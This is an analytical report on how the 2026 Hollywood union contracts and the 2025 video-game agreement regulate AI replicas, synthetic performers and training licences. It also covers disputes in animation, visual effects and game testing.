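Producers don't need an actor's consent for ordinary post-production changes, such as adjusting appearance, timing, pitch or tone. Corrections like those to the Hungarian dialogue in *The Brutalist* would therefore probably have been allowed. Larger changes also need no consent if the performance stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded.

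The 2023 contract restricted synthetic performers much less than replicas. A producer who wanted to use a synthetic performer in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The rules for replicas could not simply be extended to synthetic performers, because there is no real actor to consent or to pay.

### The writers' contract of 2026

In its agreement with the studios on 4 April 2026, the WGA kept all its 2023 rules on AI and added a requirement that studios report some training licences. Under the contract text (WGA, 2026), this applies when a studio is paid to license members' scripts to an unaffiliated company for training a commercial AI system that is open to the public. The studio must then notify the union in writing and, if the union asks, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

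Under those last words, studios must discuss payment but need not agree to it. Writers gain no veto, and the rule does not explicitly require studios to give notice before they sign. The union's own guide, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shortens the rule to a duty to give notice "including any remuneration for writers", which could easily mislead readers into thinking that studios have already agreed to pay.

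The conditions leave out several common arrangements.

| What the studio does | Must it notify the WGA? |
|---|---|
| Sells a licence to train a public chatbot on its scripts | Yes |
| Lets an outside company train a private model that only the studio can use | No, because the system is not open to the public |
| Trains its own model on its scripts | No, because it grants no licence to an outsider |
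| Provides the scripts without charging for them | No, because it receives no compensation |

Lionsgate's 2024 agreement for a custom Runway model would probably fall in the second row. Netflix could fall in the third row if it trained Eyeline's models on its own scripts. The studios have therefore agreed to report sales to outside AI companies but kept much more freedom over their own tools.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers licences for finished films. According to the union's summary, it covers licences for scripts or for productions based on them, but the contract text mentions only "literary material", and the summary notes that the contract text prevails if the two differ. A video model trained on a film learns from its pictures and sound and may never process the screenplay.

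The WGA's health fund was short of money because fewer writers were working and medical costs were rising, and this was a more urgent problem for the union than AI. The union won a projected $280 million in new company contributions over four years, but minimum pay for most work rises by 1.5 percent in the first year, compared with 5 percent in the first year of the 2023 contract. The union probably used much of its bargaining power on the fund, though more bargaining power would not necessarily have produced stronger AI terms.

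WGA members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38 percent), the union announced on 24 April (WGA, 2026). About 8,500 members voted on the 2023 contract, which ended a strike, and 99 percent approved it.

The WGA also gives writers advice that goes beyond the contract. It tells them to refuse if a producer asks to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI. Writers describe a story aloud in order to sell it, and an automatic transcript would give the producer a written version for free.

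### Tilly Norwood and the proposed tax

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated young woman created by Particle6, a production company founded by the actor Eline Van der Velden. In September 2025 Van der Velden told an industry conference in Zurich that talent agencies were interested in representing the character, which suggested that it would soon compete with actors for parts. Several well-known actors condemned the idea. SAG-AFTRA said that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor" and objected that the software behind it had been trained on real performers' work without their permission. Van der Velden replied that the character was a creative work and not a replacement for a human being.

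The character had not taken a leading role from anyone, but the affair came a few months before SAG-AFTRA's contract talks. Observers expected the union to propose what became known as the "Tilly tax". A production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

A tax on synthetic performers equal to an actor's wages would cancel the producer's saving on wages. The producer would still avoid the cost of an actor's travel, costumes and overtime, and could ask for another take at any hour. For a small part, those costs might exceed the wages, so the tax would not always have made hiring an actor cheaper. For a leading part, the two sides would have had to decide whether to base the tax on the union minimum or on a star's fee.

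Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not accept the tax because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for its members. The studios generally avoid writing rules for a technology before they know how they will use it, and they took the same position in 2023. But a tax on something no studio does costs nothing, so the refusal makes most sense if the studios wanted to keep the option of using synthetic performers later.

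### Significant additional value

SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP bargained from 9 February to 15 March 2026, then again from 27 April until they reached agreement on 2 May, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030.

Instead of the tax, the studios accepted what the union called "a principle strongly favoring human performances", according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). They also stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) adds that the producer must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule, and that if the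 producer breaks any of these commitments, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

The most useful part for the union is the requirement that a synthetic performer add significant value compared with both a digital replica and an actor in person. A replica can do nearly everything that a synthetic performer can, including falling from a roof, surviving an explosion or appearing in a place the crew never visited. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between their capabilities, and that the main difference is that a replica depends on a union member who must consent and be paid. If he is right about the technology, few producers could honestly show that a synthetic performer meets the requirement.

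Producers may be able to avoid the test because the definition of a synthetic performer covers only a character "not voiced by a natural person". If a producer hires someone to speak the lines and generates the face and body, the character seems to fall outside the definition. One performer would still have a job, but only doing voice work, and could be chosen regardless of appearance.

It is also unclear whether the definition covers generated crowds. It refers to a "role", which suits a named character better than one of the several hundred generated people behind the 20 extras on *Moses*. Extras may be easier to replace than actors with lines, so the union has a strong interest in a broad reading of the term.

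### One role from casting to arbitration

Suppose a thriller has a hotel night clerk who speaks in four scenes. Hiring an actor for the part would take three days at $1,300 a day and cost $3,900. The producer wants to generate the clerk with AI instead.

1. The producer checks whether the rule applies. The clerk is human, no actor has the part, the voice is generated and the face resembles nobody. The rule therefore applies. It would not if the clerk were a talking fox.
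2. The producer notifies SAG-AFTRA and explains what the generated clerk adds. Saving $3,900 helps the producer, but the test concerns value to the film.
3. The union compares the clerk with a human actor and with a replica. If the clerk has to fall six floors, the union can answer that a replica of a real actor could fall just as far. If the clerk ages from 20 to 90, it can point to *Here*, whose makers changed Tom Hanks's apparent age and kept his performance.
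4. The producer offers a better reason. In the last episode, guests discover that the clerk was an artificial person all along, and the director wants the audience to sense something wrong from the start. Crabtree-Ireland himself gave a synthetic character as an example of a justification that producers might use.
5. The two sides agree on terms, or the dispute goes to an arbitrator. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month.

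An arbitrator might accept the reason in step 4, but the union could still argue that a gifted actor would make a more disturbing clerk. Because the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", neither side can be sure of winning.

A producer who ignores the rules takes a gamble. Leaving aside legal fees and delay, the gamble loses money on average if

damages > saving ÷ chance of losing the case

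If using AI to generate a clerk instead of hiring an actor saves $10,000, including costumes and travel, and the producer has a one-in-four chance of losing in arbitration, damages would have to exceed $40,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. For a leading role with a saving of $2 million, damages would have to exceed $8 million at the same odds. An arbitrator may hesitate to award that much, so the threat of damages is probably more effective for small parts than for large ones. Producers also cast famous people in leading roles because audiences buy tickets to see them.

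### New limits on replicas

The rules for digital replicas changed more concretely than those for synthetic performers. The table compares the two contracts, using summaries from the unions and agents.

| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from the film's own footage, without a scan | Outside the definition of an employment-based replica, which required physical participation | Covered by the same consent and pay rules as a scanned replica |
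| Altering a performance without new consent | Allowed if it stays substantially as "scripted" | Only a script that the actor received by the last day of filming the scene counts |
| Independently created replica | Consent required; pay open to negotiation | At least the minimum daily rate, and residuals where an actor in person would earn them |
| Using a replica to dub the actor into another language | No consent required | Consent required if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
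| Using a replica during a strike | No specific ban | Banned if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Licensing performances to train public AI systems | Regular meetings about training synthetic performers | Written notice of paid licences to outside companies, and a meeting if the union asks |

The first change closes a gap between the two definitions of a replica. A producer who trained a model on footage the crew had already shot could have argued that the replica was not employment-based because nobody had scanned the actor. The replica might not have counted as independently created either, because that definition excludes actors already hired for the film.

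The new definition of "scripted" requires the actor to have seen the script before finishing the scene. A producer therefore cannot rewrite a scene after filming, alter the actor's lines to match and argue that the result followed the script.

The union reversed its earlier position on dubbing, but the change takes effect only after a long delay. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 could reach cinemas in 2028 with its American star speaking German in a cloned voice, and this rule would not require the star's consent. Even when the rule applies, it requires only the star's consent, so the German actor who would otherwise have dubbed the part gains nothing from it.

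The ban on using replicas during strikes protects the union's main source of leverage. If producers could keep filming with replicas, striking actors would lose their pay without stopping production. The ban doesn't cover alterations that need no consent, so editors could still finish scenes the actors had already performed.

Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. But they don't have to volunteer the reason when they hire the actor, so the rule is easy to satisfy unless somebody asks. A producer that sells a replica to another company remains responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules. Without that provision, a studio could pass its scans to a company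 that never signed the contract.

The duty to report training licences in the actors' contract closely resembles the one in the writers' contract, and it also guarantees only notice and a meeting about "remuneration, if any". The actors' version has the advantage of expressly covering pictures and sound. An actor's performance is recorded in the footage, so a studio can't argue that it licensed the film without the performance.

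### Can uncertainty protect actors?

In 2026, SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract by 91.42 percent on a turnout of 19.25 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. SAG-AFTRA reported 78.33 percent approval and 38.15 percent turnout in 2023. The share of eligible members who voted yes therefore fell from about 30 percent to less than 18 percent. The share who voted no also fell, from about 8 percent to under 2 percent, so the low turnout looks more like a lack of alarm than hidden opposition.

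According to RedShark News, union leaders expect the test of significant additional value, backed by arbitration, to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. But TheWrap pointed out that the test is very subjective. The studios also stated only what they "do not intend" to do, which is weaker than a ban. Because the remedy is money, a rich studio that badly wanted a synthetic performer could release the film and pay damages later, much as it would have paid the tax, but without knowing the amount in advance.

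Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that not knowing the price "is itself a deterrent" to studios, because a company takes a risk each time it relies on an arbitrator's opinion. The month of bargaining also makes planning harder, since a producer has to book stages, locations and other actors before learning whether the synthetic performer will be acceptable.

How much a month's delay matters depends on when the producer decides to generate a character. The delay has little effect if notice goes out six months before filming. But if a director discovers in post-production that a scene is missing and wants to generate a new character at once, hiring an actor may be quicker than waiting for a ruling.

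Uncertainty also tends to diminish as cases are decided. The first few arbitrations will show which reasons succeed and roughly what losing costs, and lawyers will advise their clients accordingly. If the union wins those cases, the vague test could become close to a ban. A studio that understood this would choose its first case carefully, perhaps a film about an artificial person rather than one that used a synthetic hotel clerk only to save money.

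Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that leaving the test open lets the unions and studios discuss real projects as the technology develops, and make the rules more concrete in the next contract if necessary. But the next contract is four years away instead of the usual three. Some members thought that was too long to be bound while AI was changing so quickly, according to Media City Groove. The Sora video model, for example, was released to the public and then closed in well under two years.

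The contract also binds only the producers who signed it. In China, the makers of *Sanxingdui* filled a 100-minute film with generated people and did not have to notify any American union. If audiences start to enjoy such films, American studios may argue in 2030 that the test puts them at a disadvantage.

### Directors

The Directors Guild of America had settled in June 2023 without a strike, while the writers were still picketing. Its contract established that AI is not a person and that generative AI cannot take over the duties of the guild's members. It also required studios to consult the director about using generative AI in the creative parts of a film. After consulting, a studio could still use generated backgrounds over the director's objection if the director had no contractual control over the final version.

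The directors bargained last in 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported that talks began on 11 May under their new president, Christopher Nolan, and that the old contract was due to expire on 30 June. TheWrap expected AI and the guild's health plan to be among the main issues. Replicas threaten directors less than actors, but Jon Erwin's and Eyeline's methods could change directors' jobs considerably. If a studio can alter the lighting, setting and camera position after the shoot, it needs the director's agreement for many decisions that used to be final when shooting ended.

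The guild also joined the dispute over AI training by signing the brief that the writers' and actors' unions filed in October in support of the New York Times, according to the WGA's guide. The 2026 contracts give writers and actors only a right to discuss payment for training, so a court ruling that developers need licences could be worth more to them than anything they won from the studios.

### British actors and the scanner

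Equity, the British union of performers and other creative workers, became involved in the Tilly Norwood affair through one of its members, the Scottish actor Briony Monroe, who believed that the character was based partly on her face and mannerisms. Particle6 denied this and said it had designed the character from scratch. The dispute shows how hard it is to apply rules about replicas to synthetic performers. The American contract treats a character as a replica only if people can identify the performer, and strangers may not recognise an actor even when the resemblance is strong enough to worry her.

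Equity's main dispute is with Pact, the trade association of British film and television producers, over what happens to scans of actors' faces and bodies. Actors may have to decide about a scan on the day of filming, when refusing could hold up the crew and damage their chances of another job. Refusing collectively would reduce that pressure. In December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to win better protection from AI. Turnout was 75 percent, and 99 percent of voters said yes.

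Turnout was nearly four times SAG-AFTRA's in 2026, but the vote was only indicative. It showed producers how members felt but did not legally protect actors who refused to be scanned. Under British law, Equity would have had to hold a formal ballot before organising industrial action.

Actors can put pressure on producers by refusing to be scanned only while producers need scans to make replicas. If a model can build an adequate replica from a day's footage, an actor who refuses a scan but performs on camera has already supplied the material. British actors would then need a rule like the one SAG-AFTRA obtained in 2026, which requires consent for the replica itself, however the producer makes it.

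## Disputes in games, animation and visual effects

Software can already do parts of the jobs of people who test games, rig characters or cut actors out of their backgrounds. These workers rarely have the bargaining power of a film actor, who can delay a shoot by refusing to be scanned, and many have no union. If effects artists in one country ask for limits on AI, a studio can send the shots to a vendor in another, where no American contract applies.

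Games companies also rely on contractors. These workers often earn less and have less job stability than the employees beside them, according to CWA District 2-13's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*. The CWA (Communications Workers of America) represents several groups of American game workers. A company can reduce its number of contractors without announcing a layoff by letting their contracts run out.

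The union SAG-AFTRA represents game performers, but a strike hurts a games company slowly because programmers and artists can work for months without actors, and few players buy a game for its cast.

### The video-game strike

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point* reports that the union began negotiating with ten companies in October 2022 and that 98.32 percent of voting members authorised a strike in September 2023. The companies included Activision, Electronic Arts, Take-Two, Insomniac, WB Games, Disney's character-voice company and Epic Games' subsidiary Llama Productions. Performers stopped work on 26 July 2024. The National Law Review's *Game On* reports that the previous contract, from 2017, covered more than 2,500 performers.

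The strike lasted 320 days, more than twice as long as either of the 2023 Hollywood strikes. Members could keep working for any company that signed an interim agreement containing the union's AI terms. They could also record for certain older projects that a side letter exempted from the strike. Both arrangements protected performers' incomes, and the interim agreements gave the struck companies' rivals access to actors. But the exemption let the struck companies finish some games, which probably helped them hold out.

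### Why movement was the sticking point

In motion capture, cameras or sensors record a performer's movements, and animators transfer them to a character who may look nothing like the performer. The companies wanted the AI rules to cover a replica only if people could identify the performer in it. To explain the problem, Ray Rodriguez, the union's chief contracts officer, gave Aftermath the example of a stunt performer who supplies Spider-Man's movements but can't be identified because players see only Spider-Man. Andi Norris, a movement performer on the negotiating committee, described a typical week's work to reporters: "I am a zombie, I am a soldier, I am a zombie soldier" (Fortune (2024)).

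Blending makes it even harder to identify performers. An animator can average two performers' recordings of a limp to produce a walk that resembles neither. In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) published both sides' proposals with its own commentary. According to the union, the companies had confirmed that a replica must match one performer to one character, although studios almost always blend movement.

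The union proposed using contracts and other business records to establish whose performance went into a replica, whatever the character looked like, but the companies refused. They had told the union that they did not regard all movement work as performance under the contract and viewed some of it as "data", according to The National Law Review. A studio with a large archive could use old recordings to train a model that animates new characters, the Arizona Daily Star reported, so performers' past work could be used to replace them.

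Games have reused and recombined recorded movement for decades, and the companies too had reason to worry that asking for consent every time would make ordinary production very slow. The union accepted this, and both sides agreed on a list of "processing practices" that need no consent, including noise reduction, rigging and retargeting (fitting a movement to a different body).

Some other employers had already accepted the union's view of who counts as a performer. During the strike, SAG-AFTRA (2024) published a separate contract for translating foreign games, in which the term "performer" includes motion capture.

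Under the eventual compromise, companies pay for reused movement whether or not anyone can recognise the performer. In March the union asked for a total of five times the minimum session fee for each session whose later use a company did not track. The companies offered one extra fee on top of the wage, or 1.1 if they paid later. SAG-AFTRA's *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that by May the union was asking for an extra 1.25 fees. A week later, the companies offered the same rate, or 1.35 for late payment, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025).

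Suppose the session fee is $1,000 and a performer records four sessions of sword fighting that the studio later reuses in another game. She would receive $9,000 in total at the May rate, compared with $8,000 under the companies' March offer and $20,000 under the union's. The union's demand covered replicas and AI training as well as reuse. Even so, the May rate was much closer to the companies' March offer than to the union's demand. The companies' May offer also did not settle which movement work the contract covers.

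### What the performers won

The two sides reached a deal on 9 June 2025, and the union suspended the strike two days later, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. Members approved the agreement in July by 95.04 percent to 4.96 percent (Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025)). The agreement runs until 31 October 2028. Minimum pay rose by 15.17 percent immediately, with three later rises of 3 percent each. These rises compound to almost 26 percent, though the companies described the total as more than 24 percent.

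Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that, as in film, a company needs a performer's signed and specific consent before it uses a replica. It normally can't ask for consent to future games when it first hires someone, because an actor who needs the job may feel unable to refuse. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes an exception for planned series of games. This is a big exception, since a studio has most reason to reuse a voice when a character returns in a sequel.

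**Pay.** For dialogue that a studio generates before release, the performer receives one session fee for every 300 lines of about ten words. Whether this makes the replica cheaper depends on how fast the actor works:

replica pay ÷ pay in person = lines the actor records per session ÷ 300

An actor who records 200 lines in a session would need three sessions, and so three session fees, to record 600 lines, while using a replica for them costs two. The studio saves a third of the wages, plus the recording costs. If she records 300 lines in a session, the wage saving disappears.

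Dialogue that a model generates while people play has a flat minimum of 7.5 session fees, which would cover only 2,250 lines at the per-line rate. If 10,000 players each hear 30 new lines, the model has produced 300,000 lines, which would require 1,000 fees at that rate. In March the union had wanted five fees for every year of use, or 50 for a game that runs for ten years. The companies did drop a different flat payment from an earlier version of their offer, which would have let them generate unlimited dialogue before release for as little as six fees every three years. The union feared that actors who accepted such terms would never be hired again.

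Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a performer's replica and how it calculated the payment. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, but a talking character in an already released game can keep speaking, because consent to live dialogue no longer lapses once the replica is in the game.

The largest gap concerns generated voices and bodies that don't resemble any particular person. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025) concludes that the replica rules appear not to apply if the result isn't "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, a phrase the contract doesn't clearly define. The union had already conceded much of this in March, when it said it was not trying to restrain generated characters with no verifiable connection to existing performers and asked only for a list of them after production. Neither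 law firm describes a test in the game contract like the film contract's test of "significant additional value".

Voice actors in television animation have somewhat more protection. Under the agreement described in SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024), producers who use a synthetic voice instead of an actor must notify the union and bargain over any appropriate payment.

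### The complaint over Darth Vader

Epic added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite* in May 2025, days after the companies had sent SAG-AFTRA their new offer, according to PC Gamer. On 19 May the union filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law.

James Earl Jones had agreed before he died to let his voice be copied. SAG-AFTRA said it welcomed such agreements, but it objected on behalf of other members, who had imitated Vader's voice in earlier games. The union said Llama "chose to replace the work of human performers with A.I. technology" without giving notice or bargaining over terms. The law firm Proskauer likewise concluded that the dispute was about the process, not the technology.

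The union had dropped the charge by 31 July, according to the fan site Gaming Amigos, which found no official statement about it. Members had ratified the new contract three weeks earlier, so the union may have dropped the charge to help end the dispute, but this is a guess. No ruling established whether a company has to bargain before it replaces an imitator with a licensed copy of the original voice.

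The new contract would do little for the imitators. It requires consent from the person whose voice the model copies, but not if a third party that has the performer's permission supplies the replica. The minimum payment for live dialogue would also go to the owner of the voice. Because the model does not copy her voice, an actor who used to earn a living by sounding like Vader has no claim.

Epic has continued to develop the technology. In April 2026 it introduced a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add talking AI characters, according to Carcasole's update in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*.

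### The Animation Guild's contract

The Animation Guild represents Hollywood's animation artists and writers, and had helped commission the CVL forecast of job losses. In its 2024 negotiations, it sought the right for individual members to refuse to use AI and to keep their work out of training data. The guild obtained neither, according to Best of AI's *Animation Guild Ratifies Contract Despite AI Fears* (2024), a summary of a Variety report. Members mainly got notice and consultation on AI instead.

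Both demands were difficult to win. Studios normally own the drawings their employees make, so a ban on training would have required them to give up a right. A right to refuse AI would have protected a background painter who didn't want to correct generated backgrounds, but it wouldn't necessarily have saved any jobs, because the studio could have given the task to a willing colleague.

Three members of the negotiating committee announced that they would vote against the deal because its AI terms were too weak (Animation Magazine (2024)). One was Mike Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*. In a statement published by The Animation Guild, the guild's executive board replied that more than 90 percent of the 29 people on its bargaining team had recognised the strength of the contract "given our leverage".

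Opponents of the contract believed members would have less power in three years, after studios had learned to use the tools. The board thought holding out would not produce a better offer, and the contract had other benefits, including pay rises that compound to 15 percent over its term. Members approved it with 76.1 percent of the vote, with a record number voting, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*.

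The guild then said it would lobby for laws on generative AI and for tax incentives that favour human-made work. Incentives could be more effective than another contract clause, because they would also affect studios that employ no guild members.

The contract's one direct job protection, which is not about AI, sets minimum staffing levels for writers on animated television series. Artists, whose work image and video models can replace more easily, did not get equivalent minimums for their departments.

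### Effects artists and film crews

The Animation Guild belongs to IATSE, the union of stage and film crews, which has also tried to organise effects workers. Marvel's in-house effects staff voted unanimously to join IATSE in September 2023, and a group at Disney soon followed. These employees mainly manage effects for the studio, while separate companies in several countries employ most of the artists who make the shots. A union vote at a studio does not cover those artists.

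IATSE's main contract with the studios, agreed in 2024, expires on 31 July 2027. It says that no employee has to write AI prompts in a way that displaces another employee covered by the contract. An artist in a set-design department could therefore refuse to write prompts that would put a colleague out of a job. The clause would not prevent a producer from buying the same design from an outside company.

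According to SAG-AFTRA, IATSE president Matthew Loeb called the game performers' campaign against misuse of AI a shared fight. But the crews IATSE represents will need different terms. Consent and replica fees suit someone whose voice or face a company wants to copy. A carpenter on *Moses*, where AI turned cardboard boxes into columns, has no likeness in the generated palace to license.

### Game studios and the people who test games

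Testers at Microsoft's game studios have won some of the few AI clauses that cover game developers. According to CODE-CWA, their union's campaign for technology and game workers, 376 workers at ZeniMax, the owner of *Fallout* and *Doom*, reached an agreement while negotiating their first contract that commits the company to "human-centered" uses of AI and six guiding principles. The company must also give notice when AI may affect members' work, and bargain over the effects if the union asks.

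The full contract incorporated that agreement in 2025 and added protection against arbitrary dismissal (Windows Central, *ZeniMax Media quality assurance workers reach tentative contract with Microsoft*, 2025). The company may still be able to cut testing jobs because software does the work. More than 60 testers at Blizzard have since ratified a three-year contract with rules on AI, according to CWA District 2-13's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard*.

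These contracts cover a few hundred people who do one of the tasks that companies most want to automate. Square Enix's target of automating 70 percent of its testing applies in Japan, where an American union can't bargain over it.

Microsoft's agreements also don't protect its employees in Europe. In July 2025 its Stockholm-based subsidiary King, the maker of *Candy Crush*, was cutting about 200 jobs. Workers there told the trade site MobileGamer.biz that AI tools were replacing the level designers and copywriters who had helped build them. Microsoft said that month's cuts across its games business were meant to reduce layers of management and increase focus on areas of growth.

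Either account could be true of some of the jobs. The workers spoke anonymously and had lost or feared losing their jobs, while a company has good reasons not to tell players that software designs their levels. King could settle much of the question by publishing how many levels it releases and how many people design them, since management layers would not explain steady output from half the designers.

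Other disputes abroad have been about voice acting. Some German dubbing actors refused Netflix jobs in early 2026 over contract terms on AI training, and Japanese voice actors have campaigned since 2024 against unauthorised copies of their voices. A boycott can work well in dubbing because audiences notice when a familiar star has a different voice, though it works less well for anonymous minor roles.

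### Which terms limit automation

| Protection | Who has it | What it requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Game performers | Agreement before using an identifiable replica | Limits copying of that person |
| Pay for each use | Game performers | One session fee per 300 generated lines | Prices automation |
| Flat payment | Game performers | At least 7.5 session fees for live dialogue | Prices it, but extra lines are free |
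| Notice after release | Game performers | A report on replica use within 90 days | Helps performers enforce the other terms |
| Notice and bargaining | Television animation voice actors; ZeniMax testers | Talks about synthetic voices, or about AI's effects on work | Can delay automation or raise its price |
| Consultation | Animation Guild members | Discussion of AI use | Depends on the employer's goodwill |
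| Limit on prompting | IATSE crews | No duty to write prompts that displace a covered colleague | Blocks one way of replacing people |
| Minimum staffing | Television animation writers | A set number of writers on a series | Limits job cuts |

The need for an actor's consent limits automation only when the studio needs that particular actor. The actor who plays the hero of a long series can refuse a replica and expect another recording session. If an actor with three lines as a harbour guard refuses, the studio can generate a voice that isn't modelled on any real person.

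A high enough payment can remove the reason to automate, though it doesn't let anyone refuse automation. The fee for pre-generated lines comes close to doing this for an actor who records quickly, but the flat fee for live dialogue does not, because its cost per line falls towards zero as more people play.

Minimum staffing is the only protection in the table that keeps a set number of people employed regardless of what the software can do. It is also the hardest to extend to effects and games, where project staffing needs vary widely and much of the work goes to outside companies. Even for writers, the minimum applies to each series, so a studio that orders fewer series still needs fewer writers.
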